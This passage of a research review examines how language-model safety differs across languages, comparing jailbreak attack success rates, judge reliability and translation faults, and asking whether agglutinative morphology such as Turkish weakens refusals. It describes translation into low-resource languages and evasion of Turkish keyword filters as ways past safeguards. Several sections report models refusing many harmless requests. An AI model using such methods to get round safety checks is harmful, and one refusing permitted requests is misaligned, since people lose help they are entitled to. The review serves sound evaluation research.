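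Translation quality is harder to assess. MSafeTemp checked every translated template, with up to three rounds of repairs. Migone found that bypasses were concentrated in certain language families, and that much the same families were weak across models. Migone also found that this pattern was confounded with degenerate (broken-down) translations, so a family's apparent weakness may partly reflect how badly the translation system handled it. Bad translation is not the whole explanation, because the differences between models in this pattern were statistically significant and remained so under every control Migone applied.

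Bad translation can make a language look less safe than it is, but it may also hide a weakness. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* tested older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that single translated prompts were mostly ineffective. Replacing machine translation with human translation raised the jailbreak rate by 12% in relative terms in isiXhosa and more than quadrupled it in isiZulu.

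### Rankings that change without new answers

Migone also calculated the bypass rate in three ways that are meant to estimate the same quantity but condition differently on English safety. Nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method, even though all three methods used the same answers.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Model A answers 90 of 100 prompts safely in English, and model B answers 60 safely, all of them among A's 90. After translation, A fails on 27 of its 90 prompts and B fails on 15 of its 60, so A has the higher bypass rate, at 30% against 25%. But A's 90 include 30 prompts that B failed in English, and these are probably harder. If 18 of A's 27 failures come from those 30, then A fails on 9 of the 60 prompts that both models answered safely in English, or 15%, compared with 25% for B.

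Both calculations are valid. The first gives the risk among the prompts each model handles safely in English, and the second compares the models on the same prompts. A model that is safer in English can look worse on the first because its set of prompts is harder. Ranking models by bypass rate is therefore hard to interpret, even when the individual rates are informative.

### Seven African languages

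TukaBench allows a more direct comparison of recent models. Akinode and colleagues translated JailbreakBench, an English set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, into Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yoruba and isiXhosa. Native speakers corrected the machine translation of every prompt. GPT-4.1 labelled each answer as harmful, refused or "deflected", which roughly corresponds to an invalid answer.

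The table gives ASRs for the translated direct requests. Each language has 100 prompts, so one answer is worth one percentage point.

| Model | English | Mean of seven African languages | Lowest African language | Highest African language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 15.0% | Hausa, 8% | Amharic, 22% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 2.9% | Swahili, 0% | Yoruba, 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 32.1% | Amharic, 8% | Yoruba, 58% |
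| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 7.6% | Amharic, 3% | Igbo, 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 4.4% | Amharic, 0% | isiXhosa, 10% |
| Grok 4.3 | 10% | 8.0% | isiXhosa, 2% | Yoruba, 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% | 18.3% | Hausa and Swahili, 9% | Chichewa, 29% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 19.3% | Swahili, 8% | Yoruba, 30% |

The gap in OpenAI's models fell from 12 points in GPT-4o to about 2 in GPT-5.2, but some recent models still have very large gaps. DeepSeek 3.2 had a perfect English score but failed almost a fifth of the time in the African languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same English ASR as Opus 4.8 but answered more than half of the Yoruba requests unsafely. Its bypass rate, calculated by Migone's method, must be between about 31% and 33%. Migone's range is therefore plausible for some models even with human-corrected translations.

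The least safe language varies from model to model. Akinode and colleagues found that, among languages written in the Latin alphabet, those with more resources tended to do better, but this pattern held only for groups of languages and had exceptions. Lemofouet and colleagues, in their review, describe a steadier decline in IndicJR, a test in 12 Indic languages.

### How local content changes the gap

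TukaBench also includes two sets of prompts about African settings. For one, native speakers adapted the JailbreakBench requests, adding local names and institutions. For the other, people in Nigeria wrote 343 new prompts in English, and the team discarded those that GPT-5.2 easily refused. Translators then adapted both sets for each language. These are the English ASRs followed by the means for the seven African languages:

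| Model | Translated requests | Adapted requests | Locally written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.0% → 2.9% | 7.0% → 11.4% | 9.3% → 12.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0% → 4.4% | 11.0% → 7.9% | 19.8% → 12.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.0% → 32.1% | 17.0% → 37.7% | 22.7% → 29.7% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.0% → 19.3% | 12.0% → 20.3% | 22.2% → 19.8% |

Akinode and colleagues conclude that tests based only on translation underestimate the risk in real use. The overall level of unsafe answers supports this, but the local prompts also succeeded much more often in English, so the gap between languages shrank or reversed for three of these four models. DeepSeek's gap fell from 19 points to slightly below zero. The weaker protection that speakers of African languages appear to get is, on these prompts, largely weaker protection against this kind of content in any language.

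The results also seem to conflict with MSafeTemp, in which local names rarely made attacks stronger, but the two tests changed different things. Neuwinger and colleagues kept the same template and replaced only its fillings, with some rephrasing to fit. Akinode and colleagues note that their adapted requests are richer than the originals and not directly equivalent to them, and the locally written set had been filtered for difficulty. The extra detail or difficulty could explain the higher ASRs even if culture had no effect of its own.

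Two models appear in both studies, and the choice of prompts strongly affected their ASRs. It had a much smaller effect on the gap between English and the other languages. On MSafeTemp's HarmBench prompts, Qwen3.5-27B had an ASR of 0.5% in English and 0.4% after translation. On TukaBench's three sets combined, its ASR was 5.4% in English and 7.9% in six African languages. Gemma-4-31B had ASRs of 6.5% and 4.2% on the first test and 15.4% and 16.6% on the second.

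### Answers that are neither harmful nor refusals

Across the 16 models in TukaBench's main comparison, the average attack success rate on the three sets combined rose only from 15.8% in English to 17.2% in six African languages. The refusal rate changed much more, falling from 78.1% to 62.7%. Invalid answers replaced most of the lost refusals, rising from 6.1% to 20.1%.

These invalid answers sometimes turn harmful when the model understands the language better. Between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, the share of invalid answers to the locally written Amharic prompts fell from about 50% to 27%, while the ASR rose from 13.1% to 18.4%. An automated attack on the models also turned some invalid answers into harmful ones.

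By contrast, mixing English into the prompts, as bilingual people often do in conversation, reduced both invalid answers and the average ASR. The ASR fell by between 0.9 and 7.9 points for the six models compared. Better comprehension can therefore lead to more refusals or to more harmful answers, depending on the model.

Results were similar for harmless requests, which the models did not clearly refuse more often in six African languages than in English. GPT-5.2, which had some of the lowest ASRs, refused 72% of them in English and an average of 59% in the African languages. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 46% and 42%, respectively. Ordinary users would see fewer refusals, because JailbreakBench's harmless requests are designed to resemble its harmful ones. Invalid answers were more common in the African languages. In Amharic, DeepSeek 3.2 gave an invalid answer to 47% of the harmless requests,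 compared with 11% in English.

### What native speakers found

All of these percentages depend on GPT-4.1's judgement. To check it, Akinode and colleagues had native speakers label 1,500 answers, which five models gave to the same 50 harmful prompts in each of six languages. Three speakers labelled each answer, and the researchers took the majority label.

| Language | Refused | Harmful | Invalid | Judge's agreement with the majority |
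|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 61.6% | 29.2% | 9.2% | 79.8% |
| Hausa | 42.8% | 47.6% | 9.6% | 69.5% |
| Chichewa | 36.4% | 41.6% | 22.0% | 66.1% |
| Yoruba | 26.8% | 34.4% | 38.8% | 60.6% |
| Igbo | 26.8% | 22.0% | 51.2% | 57.8% |
| Amharic | 15.2% | 21.6% | 63.2% | 57.0% |

The models refused far less often in Amharic and Igbo than in Swahili, and most of their answers in those two languages were off target, so the lower figures in the harmful column don't show that the models were safer there. The judge was also least reliable in those two languages. Replacing it with newer models raised overall agreement only slightly, from 65.1% to 69.5% with Gemini 3.5 and 68.2% with Claude Opus 5.

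The native speakers may have found many harmful answers that the judge missed. They labelled 34% of GPT-5.2's Hausa answers harmful, whereas the judge's figure was below 10% on each of the three prompt sets. The 50 prompts may have been unusually difficult, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the difference is large enough to cast doubt on the small gaps the judge found for the safest models. Native speakers did not label a matching set of English answers, so their labels can't be used to calculate a corrected gap.

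### Outside tests of the largest developers' models

Developers accept that the problem exists. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) acknowledges evidence that safety training can degrade outside English, especially in lower-resource languages and in prompts that mix languages. The document covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

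In better-supported languages, the strongest models may have almost no gap. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) tested 14 models on 670 prompts in each of four languages, including English, and scored their answers for safety from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 both in English and across all four languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 0.91 in English to 0.89 across all four, a much smaller gap than in Yoruba and Chichewa. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53, while two DeepSeek models scored slightly higher across the four languages than in English.

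The four-language score includes the English prompts, which makes the differences look smaller than they are. Without them, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average would be about 0.49, a drop of 0.16 instead of 0.12. The average drop for the 12 models without perfect scores would rise from about 0.03 to 0.04. A perfect score applies only to the prompts and languages in the test. Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 here but answered 10% of TukaBench's translated requests in isiXhosa unsafely.

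## Does rich morphology itself make a language less safe?

Turkish builds words differently from English and has less text online, and either difference could weaken a model's refusals. The evidence that word structure matters on its own is weak. In one large test, languages that build words as Turkish does had slightly higher attack success rates (ASRs) on average than other languages. But ASRs within that group differed far more than the two averages did, and the test can't rule out differences in training data as the cause.

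### How Turkish builds words

Turkish is an agglutinative language, which means that it forms words by attaching a chain of separable suffixes, each usually adding one element of meaning. Raja (2026), in *வேர்ச்சொல் (VerChol)*, gives the example *anlayabildiklerimizden*, "from the things we were able to understand":

| Piece | What it adds |
|---|---|
| anla- | understand |
| -yabil | ability |
| -dik | turns the verb into a noun |
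| -ler | plural |
| -imiz | our |
| -den | from |

In fusional languages, by contrast, one ending often carries several meanings. The *-é* in Spanish *hablé* ("I spoke") marks person, number and tense together. Words in Vietnamese, Thai and Chinese barely change form. There are no sharp boundaries between these types, and many languages mix them.

A single Turkish root may have millions of forms (Arnett and Bergen, 2024, *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*). Most of those forms are rare, even in a large collection of text.

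Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list and need not be whole words. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, builds this list by repeatedly merging pieces that often occur side by side in a sample of text. The cuts therefore depend on frequency and may not match the grammar. Raja's example is *evlerinden* ("from their houses"), which consists of *ev*, *ler*, *in* and *den* but may be split into *evle* and *rinden*. The root *ev* ("house") then has no token of its own.

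Longer words also take more tokens. Raja estimates about 1.8 tokens per Turkish word with GPT-4o's tokenizer and 2.5 with Llama 3.1's, compared with 1.2 per English word. These figures exaggerate the disadvantage, because one Turkish word often means what would take several words in English. They also depend heavily on the tokenizer. Tamil, another agglutinative language, takes 12.4 tokens per word with Llama 3.1's tokenizer and 3.2 with GPT-4o's, although the grammar is the same.

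### How long words might weaken a refusal

These features suggest a way for morphology to undermine safety training:

1. Turkish spreads each root over many word forms, so a model meets most of the forms rarely in training.
2. The tokenizer cuts those forms in inconsistent places, so the model links them less reliably to the root and to each other.
3. A harmful request that contains such forms therefore resembles the English requests in the safety training less closely, and the model fails to refuse it.
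4. The model still understands the request well enough to give a useful answer.

This is a hypothesis, and its last two steps are hard to combine. If unfamiliar word forms impair the model's understanding in general, it will probably give an invalid answer. To give an unsafe one, it must process the request well enough to carry it out but fail to detect the harm. That is possible, because refusal and comprehension may depend on different features of the text, but it doesn't follow from poor tokenization alone.

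If rich morphology itself makes a language less safe, agglutinative languages should have higher attack success rates than other languages with similar amounts of training data and developer support.

### Do models find agglutinative languages harder?

Arnett and Bergen tested the first part of this argument, which concerns how well models learn a language. They first confirmed that a difference exists. In one analysis, they compared 1,989 small monolingual models covering 252 languages, trained on matched numbers of tokens. Agglutinative languages had higher perplexity than fusional ones, meaning that models predicted their text less well, even after they accounted for model size, amount of data and language family.

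They then looked for the cause, starting with the tokenizer. Their measure, MorphScore, checks one boundary in each test word, usually the one between the stem and a suffix. A tokenizer scores 1 if it cuts there and 0 if it doesn't, and the measure skips words that the tokenizer leaves whole. Splitting *books* into *book* and *s* scores 1, while *boo* and *ks* scores 0. Across 22 languages, the average score was 66.3% for agglutinative languages and 53.3% for fusional ones, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Languages with higher scores did not have lower perplexity either.

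Inefficient tokenization did not explain much of the variation in perplexity either. Agglutinative languages needed 3.5% more tokens on average to express the same content, but the number of tokens did not correlate with perplexity. A measure of how evenly a tokenizer uses its vocabulary accounted for about 3% of the variation, compared with 10% for morphological type.

Arnett and Bergen found a better explanation in how researchers measure training data. Computers store text as bytes, and some languages need more bytes than others to express the same content, partly because of their scripts. If a language needs twice as many bytes as English, a training file of the same size contains half as much information. Arnett and Bergen then looked at a second set of models whose developers had adjusted the amount of training text for this difference. Perplexity was still higher on average for agglutinative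 languages (143.6 against 132.6), but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that differences in training data explain the gap and that no language is inherently harder for a model because of its morphology.

### Objections to the data explanation

Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) dispute that conclusion in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*. Arnett and Bergen's last comparison changed the languages, tokenizers and vocabulary sizes along with the amount of data, so any of these could have narrowed the gap. Only three languages appeared in all three of their main tests. The remaining gap had a p-value of 7.7%, so if the groups were really equal, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about once in 13 repetitions. Failing to reach the usual 5% threshold is weak evidence that no difference exists.

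Their objection to MorphScore matters more for Turkish, because the measure checks only one boundary per word. The Turkish word *arabaları* consists of *araba* ("car"), a plural suffix and one other suffix. A tokenizer that splits it into *araba* and *ları* gets a full score even though it leaves the two suffixes joined. The group averages also hide variation between languages. English had the second-highest MorphScore of all 22 languages, and five fusional languages scored above Turkish.

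When Poelman and colleagues checked every boundary, neither group consistently scored higher. On a scale that penalizes both missed and unnecessary cuts, Turkish scored 46.9 out of 100, English 40.2, Hungarian 56.3 and Finnish 25.1. Hungarian and Finnish are both agglutinative, so even poor tokenization is not inherent to agglutinative languages.

Poelman and colleagues suggest a different reason why agglutination might make text harder to predict, which is that more tokens can follow a given token inside a word. In the proceedings of the European Parliament, they counted an average of 7.1 different following tokens for Finnish and 6.7 for Hungarian, but only 2.1 for English. They did not train models to test whether this makes prediction harder. Lithuanian, a fusional language, also averaged 6.3, about the same as agglutinative Estonian.

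Other recent work mostly finds that morphology has a small effect or one that depends on other factors. Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor (2025), in *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages*, extended MorphScore and found that it explained little of the variation in five models' performance on seven tasks. A review, *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), concludes that morphology is a much weaker predictor once researchers control for tokenization or exposure to the language, and that its effect depends on both.

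*Dependency Parsing Across the Resource Spectrum* (2026), however, found a modest penalty for morphological complexity in tests of grammatical analysis that included African languages, even after controlling for the amount of data. The penalty was smaller for a model with extra training on African text, which suggests that more data can offset part of it. But the complexity measure actually measured variety of vocabulary, and one language, isiXhosa, strongly influenced the result.

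These studies measure general skills such as prediction and parsing. A model could be slightly worse at predicting Turkish text and still refuse every harmful request in Turkish, so finding out whether morphology affects refusal requires safety data.

### What the safety results look like by language type

MSafeTemp, the 60-language safety test, offers a rough check. Neuwinger and colleagues published ASRs for each language but did not sort them by word structure. The groupings and averages below are a new calculation from their figures, without a formal statistical test. These are the ASRs for two models on translated HarmBench requests, with English prompts built from the same templates:

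| Language | Word structure | Llama-3.3-70B | Olmo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Fusional, with few endings | 8.0% | 0.2% |
| Turkish | Agglutinative | 11.5% | 14.1% |
| Korean | Agglutinative | 11.0% | 15.4% |
| Japanese | Agglutinative | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Finnish | Agglutinative | 8.8% | 16.6% |
| Estonian | Agglutinative | 2.5% | 20.4% |
| Hungarian | Agglutinative | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Greek | Fusional | 10.2% | 24.4% |
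| Bengali | Mixed | 14.0% | 25.1% |
| Vietnamese | Little inflection | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| Thai | Little inflection | 4.5% | 12.2% |
| Chinese | Little inflection | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| Yoruba | Little inflection | 16.0% | 16.8% |

Llama's results give the hypothesis little support. Its ASR was nearly ten times as high in Turkish as in Hungarian, although both languages are agglutinative and use the Latin alphabet. Its rates in Hungarian and Estonian were also well below its rate in English. With up to 3,000 prompts per language, differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Llama's ASR was highest in Yoruba, which has little inflection.

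With Olmo, the order reverses and Hungarian is less safe than Turkish. Greek and Bengali have even higher unsafe rates, so the reversal does little to support the hypothesis. Albanian, a fusional language, reached 25.8%. The two models' different tokenizers might explain some of the reversal, but the cause would then be how the tokenizer handles a particular language, not agglutination in general.

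Picking out individual languages can mislead, so the next table compares averages for seven agglutinative languages that rely mainly on suffixes (the six in the table above plus Basque) and 50 other languages. It leaves out Swahili and Zulu, which are agglutinative but also use many prefixes. The final column also leaves out the Germanic and Romance languages, many of which are closely related to English or have unusually large amounts of text.

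| Model | Seven agglutinative languages | 50 other languages | 35 others, without Germanic and Romance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.9% | 4.7% | 5.9% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 16.6% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 5.1% | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| Apertus-8B | 12.0% | 9.7% | 10.1% |
| Apertus-70B | 16.8% | 12.6% | 13.5% |

The average attack success rate (ASR) is higher for agglutinative languages in all five models, by between 1 and 4 percentage points. Removing the Germanic and Romance languages from the comparison shrinks the difference for every model. For Olmo, it falls from 3.6 points to 1.3. The other three models in the study had average ASRs below 2%, too low for a useful comparison.

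This pattern is consistent with a small effect of morphology, but it is weak evidence for one. The group has only seven languages, and three of them (Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian) belong to the same family. Agreement between the five models adds less evidence than it seems to, because they all answered the same translated prompts. The classification is also debatable. For example, Arnett and Bergen treat Armenian as agglutinative, but here it is counted among the "others".

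### Data, script and language support

The amount of training data is the most obvious alternative explanation. Vietnamese and Yoruba both have little inflection and use the Latin alphabet, but Llama's attack success rate was 1.9% in Vietnamese and 16.0% in Yoruba. Vietnamese has far more text online. A proper comparison would require knowing how much text in each language each model was trained on.

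The effect of script is harder to separate from other factors. Llama had a high ASR in Japanese, Korean, Greek and Bengali, none of which uses the Latin alphabet, and a tokenizer built mainly from English text may split words in unfamiliar scripts into very small pieces. But Llama's ASR was only 4.4% in Russian and 3.4% in Arabic, so a non-Latin script does not by itself produce a high ASR.

Developers also support some languages more than others, as with SeaLLM-v2 and Javanese, and may have trained a model on more refusals in Hungarian than in Turkish. Translated text could help too, since Hungarian and Estonian are official languages of the European Union and have many documents with matching English versions. Finnish has the same advantage, but Llama's ASR in Finnish was still 8.8%.

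Other safety tests allow a few comparisons between languages at the same resource level. In Deng and colleagues' medium-resource group, ChatGPT and GPT-4 both gave fewer unsafe answers to direct requests in Korean, which is agglutinative, than in Thai. In TukaBench, which tests models in African languages, Yoruba was the least safe language for four of the eight models, while Swahili, which is agglutinative, was the safest or tied for safest for three.

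MSafeTemp does not compare Turkish with a close relative, since Turkish is the only Turkic language in the set. Kazakh would be an especially informative addition because it builds words in much the same way as Turkish but has less text available and is usually written in Cyrillic.

### A Polish study of a different kind of attack

Research on Polish sometimes comes up in this debate, although it concerns how reliably models classify text rather than how safe they are. In *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025) made small changes, such as spelling mistakes, to important words in Polish texts. They then had three open models classify the texts, in tasks that included judging the sentiment of reviews and spotting unfair contract terms. The changes often altered the models' answers.

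Their "attack success rate" is the share of correct classifications that became wrong after the change, so it doesn't measure harmful answers or refusals. They suggest that similar changes could help harmful requests get past a model's safeguards, but they didn't test this. Lemofouet and colleagues cite the study as finding higher success rates in Polish than in English, but the study didn't test English.

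The study also provides little evidence about morphology. Polish is morphologically rich but fusional, and most of the changes were misspellings that could occur in any language. The models were unreliable even on the original texts, with accuracy between 33% and 87%, so some of their answers may have been easy to change in either direction. Testing the effect of morphology would require replacing one correct form of a word with another.

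### How inflection complicates the tests

Rich morphology can affect a model's safety score without changing how safe the model is, because it makes good test prompts harder to write. Many tests insert different words into a fixed sentence. In English, any city name can follow "a trip to". In Turkish, the name takes an ending that depends on its vowels and final sound, as in *Ankara'ya* ("to Ankara") and *İzmir'e* ("to İzmir"). A program that pastes in names without adjusting the ending will produce grammatical errors.

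Neuwinger and colleagues found that simply substituting words produced ungrammatical prompts in several languages, including Korean and Zulu, so they had Gemma write each prompt in full around the chosen words, with the right endings. They did not add a separate grammar check, because an earlier one had raised mostly false alarms in German and sometimes introduced new errors.

The human check covered 11 languages, none of them agglutinative, so it doesn't measure how well this worked in Turkish. Naturalness scores ranged from 4.99 out of 5 in English to 3.38 in Greek, which had only one rater. Some of the difference between agglutinative and other languages in MSafeTemp could therefore come from awkward prompts.

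Keyword filters have a related weakness. A filter that looks for the exact Turkish word *kitap* ("book") misses *kitaplar* ("books") and *kitabım* ("my book"). Matching any word that begins with *kitap* catches the plural but still misses *kitabım*, where the *p* becomes a *b*. A shorter stem catches all three, but it also catches *kitabe* ("inscription"). A blocklist translated word for word from English into Turkish will therefore leave gaps, however well the underlying model refuses harmful requests.

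The same problem affects studies that detect refusals by searching for stock phrases. "I can't help" might be *yardımcı olamam* or *yardımcı olamıyorum* in Turkish. If the list contains only one of these forms, the study will count some refusals as successful attacks and overstate the ASR. A judge model avoids this error but may make others.

### How to isolate morphology

None of the safety studies discussed here isolates morphology, because they compare natural languages, which differ in many ways at once. Lemofouet and colleagues, who reviewed 50 studies, attribute weak safety in low-resource languages mainly to uneven training data, too few native-language examples of preferred answers, poor transfer of safety training and a lack of culturally aware tests. They do not list morphology among the main causes. Outside safety research, *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order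 learnability in language models* (2026) also describes the effects of morphology as difficult to isolate, partly because languages vary by degree rather than falling into distinct types.

A cleaner experiment would change only the word structure. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) describes how researchers already use artificial languages to study what models learn easily. For a safety test, they could convert a large English corpus into an artificial language with its own vocabulary and grammatical markers. One version would attach the markers to words as suffixes, and the other would write the same markers in the same order as separate words.

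Two otherwise identical models would each learn ordinary English and one of these versions, then receive the same safety training in English only. Both would use the same tokenizer method and vocabulary size. If the model with suffixes answered more harmful requests but understood harmless ones equally well, morphology would be the likely cause. If it only gave more invalid answers, the problem would be comprehension. Repeating the experiment with more text would show whether the difference disappears.

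A study of real Turkish could start from a design that Poelman and colleagues propose for separating the effects of data and morphology. They suggest training pairs of models that share a language, tokenizer, architecture and test set, but giving one model in each pair extra text to compensate for the number of bytes its language needs. Giving both models the same safety training would then show how much the extra text alone lowers the Turkish ASR.

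An easier test would use existing models. Native speakers could write two natural versions of each harmful request with the same meaning, one using common word forms and the other using rare ones, and do the same for harmless requests. A higher ASR for the rare forms would directly support the hypothesis if the speakers found both versions equally clear.

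## How much of the measured gap comes from the test itself?

The test itself probably accounts for little of the measured gap when recent large models are given direct requests. Zhang and colleagues examined 1.9 million answers to the MultiJail prompts and found that bad translation, misunderstood prompts and judging errors each had small effects on average. But the method can determine the result when a study tests small models or uses elaborate jailbreak prompts. In one experiment with low-resource languages, changing the judge moved the gap from 83 percentage points to minus 5.

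In about a third of the set-ups behind the 1.9 million answers, the model gave unsafe answers more often in English than in any of the nine other languages. This is evidence against the common assumption that English is the safest language.

### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on the 315 MultiJail prompts in all ten languages. They ran most of the models at four settings that control how random the answers are, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered each prompt ten times in each language.

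An ordinary attack success rate (ASR) would mix several things together. If a model fails more often in Swahili than in English, the model may be weak in Swahili, Swahili may be hard for every model, or a few of the Swahili prompts may be faulty. To separate these, the team borrowed item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Here the models are the students, the prompts are the questions, and a safe answer counts as correct:

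P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

| Term | Belongs to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model | How reliably it answers safely in general |
| δ | The model in one language | How much better or worse it does in that language |
| β | The prompt | How hard the prompt is to answer safely |
| γ | The language | Extra difficulty that the language adds to every prompt |
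| τ | The prompt in one language | Extra difficulty of that prompt in that language |
| α | The prompt | How sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there.

Suppose α = 1, θ = 1 and β = −2. In English the bracket comes to 3, and the chance of an unsafe answer is 4.7%. In another language, with γ = 0.3, the chance is 6.3%. If this prompt also has τ = 1 in that language, perhaps because of a mistranslation, the chance rises to 15.4%. An ordinary test would show a gap of almost 11 percentage points on this prompt, although the language as a whole accounts for less than 2 of them.

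The terms measure difficulty, so they don't convert into a fixed number of percentage points. At the study's average α of 2.7, the same changes would raise the chance of an unsafe answer only from 0.03% to about 1%.

The answers alone don't determine how much of the difficulty belongs to γ and how much to τ. If every Swahili prompt were equally hard, either γ or all the τ values could account for it. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 "anchor" prompts that seemed to behave alike across languages and held τ near zero for them. They tested this step on simulated data in which half of the prompts had a real gap. When the simulated gaps resembled those in their own data, 27% of the chosen anchors had a real gap. When all the gaps went in the same direction, 60% did, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. The split between γ and τ is therefore unreliable if many prompts are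 harder in the same languages, though this doesn't affect the raw ASRs.

The formula did predict answers well. Given one safe and one unsafe answer that the team had held back, it gave the safe one the higher probability 94% of the time. A simple table of average rates for each prompt and language did so 89% of the time.

### Models that are less safe in English

English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 configurations of Grok, xAI's model family. Configurations of the same model behave similarly, so the 22 are not all independent cases, but the share was about the same when the team counted each model once (6 of 16).

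Grok's ASR, averaged over all its configurations, was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali, its safest language. The rates were 35.4% and 18.8% in the eight configurations that answer without first writing out their reasoning, and 10.0% and 6.8% in those with reasoning. When Deng and colleagues used the same prompts in 2023, Bengali was the least safe language for both ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Grok makes up over a quarter of the 61 configurations, which helps explain why English also had the highest ASR across all of them. But the estimates for individual prompts show a similar pattern. Setting aside the anchors and each model's own strengths, only 44% of prompts were harder in Javanese than in English. The share was 34% for Swahili and between 17% and 27% for the other seven languages.

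Zhang and colleagues can't say why this happens. One possible explanation is that the MultiJail prompts work better in English because they were written in it. The team gives three reasons to doubt this: odd-sounding translations should make the other languages less safe, translation quality explains very little of the variation between prompts, and a fault in the prompts should affect every developer's models alike. The first and third reasons are weaker than they look, because awkward wording might confuse one model and make another more cautious. The pattern also appeared on XSafety, which Wang and colleagues drew mostly from a Chinese safety set, and this is stronger evidence against the explanation. Developers may also have balanced helpfulness and refusal differently, but nobody has tested that possibility by examining the models' internals.

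Smaller studies have found similar reversals. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested three models on 60 requests about West African settings, each in four tenses, and had native speakers draft the Hausa versions. Claude 4.5 Opus gave unsafe answers 62.9% of the time in English and 55.4% in Hausa. GPT-5.1 gave them more often in Hausa (69.2%) than in English (54.6%). With only 60 underlying requests, chance could account for Claude's difference.

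The direction of the gap can also depend on the type of harm. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that English was slightly safer overall when government AI institutes from several countries tested two open models in ten languages. But on privacy prompts, the share of acceptable answers was about 8% lower in English than in the best other language for one model and 14% lower for the other.

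### Faults in the MultiJail prompts

Native speakers translated MultiJail, but the translations still contain errors. Zhang and colleagues had one native speaker per language re-rate the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions. Of these 945 translations, the raters judged 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 noticeably flawed, or 11% in total.

Some translation errors make a model look less safe in a language than it is, because they remove the harmful part of the prompt. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming a car, and in Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it. A model has less reason to refuse these milder questions, yet 57% of the answers to the Bengali car prompt still counted as unsafe.

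Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variance in τ across all the prompts, because bad translations were rare. But the average τ was 0.58 for prompts with poor or unintelligible translations, compared with 0.13 for those with good ones.

The 1% figure doesn't include every possible effect of translation. If a translator makes every prompt in a language slightly awkward, the formula assigns the effect to γ, and τ doesn't change. The direct correlation between translation quality and safe answers is a broader check, and it was also weak. It was between 0.11 and 0.21 on two automatic measures, or 1% to 4% of the variance. No native speakers rated the Swahili or Javanese prompts, where problems are perhaps most likely.

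A single faulty prompt can still distort a general finding. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps cluster in physical harms such as theft and weapons. Among the 100 largest gaps, theft has the highest average τ, at 4.02. But the car prompt accounts for at least eight of the 18 theft cases. Without those eight, the theft average falls to about 2.1, slightly below the average for discrimination, which they present as a harm with smaller gaps. The result for weapons doesn't depend on this prompt.

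Some large gaps remained even when the translation was perfect. Native speakers judged that 12 of 30 such cases involved an idea that doesn't carry over well, such as an American Social Security number or the FBI. The team did not report how often this occurs in prompts with small gaps, so it is hard to know whether 12 is a lot.

Some prompts may not be harmful. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals using the writer's credit card details. These ratings did not correlate with τ, so harmless prompts probably don't create gaps between languages. They do affect the ASR, because a refusal to help someone protect a credit card is scored as safe.

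### Misunderstood prompts

A language can look safer than it is if the model misunderstands the prompts. To see whether this explained Grok's results, Zhang and colleagues used another model to flag answers that showed Grok had not understood the language. It flagged 2.2% of Grok's answers in the three low-resource languages, from 0.7% in Bengali to 4.0% in Javanese. Removing these and other unusable answers changed each ASR by less than one percentage point. The corrected ASR was 22.3% in English and 12.5% in Bengali.

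The problem is much larger in small open models. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports results for Meta's Llama-3-8B on the same prompts, with two different judges. Neither judge found any invalid answers in English. These are the Swahili results:

| Judge | Safe | Unsafe | Invalid | ASR over all answers | ASR without invalid answers |
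|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88 | 129 | 94 | 41.5% | 59.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 111 | 133 | 71 | 42.2% | 54.5% |

The judges agree closely on how many answers were unsafe but less closely on which of the others were invalid. Leaving out the invalid answers raises the ASR by 12 to 18 points and adds a source of disagreement. The Swahili gap is large under any of these counts, since the English ASR was about 3%.

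### What judging errors do to a comparison

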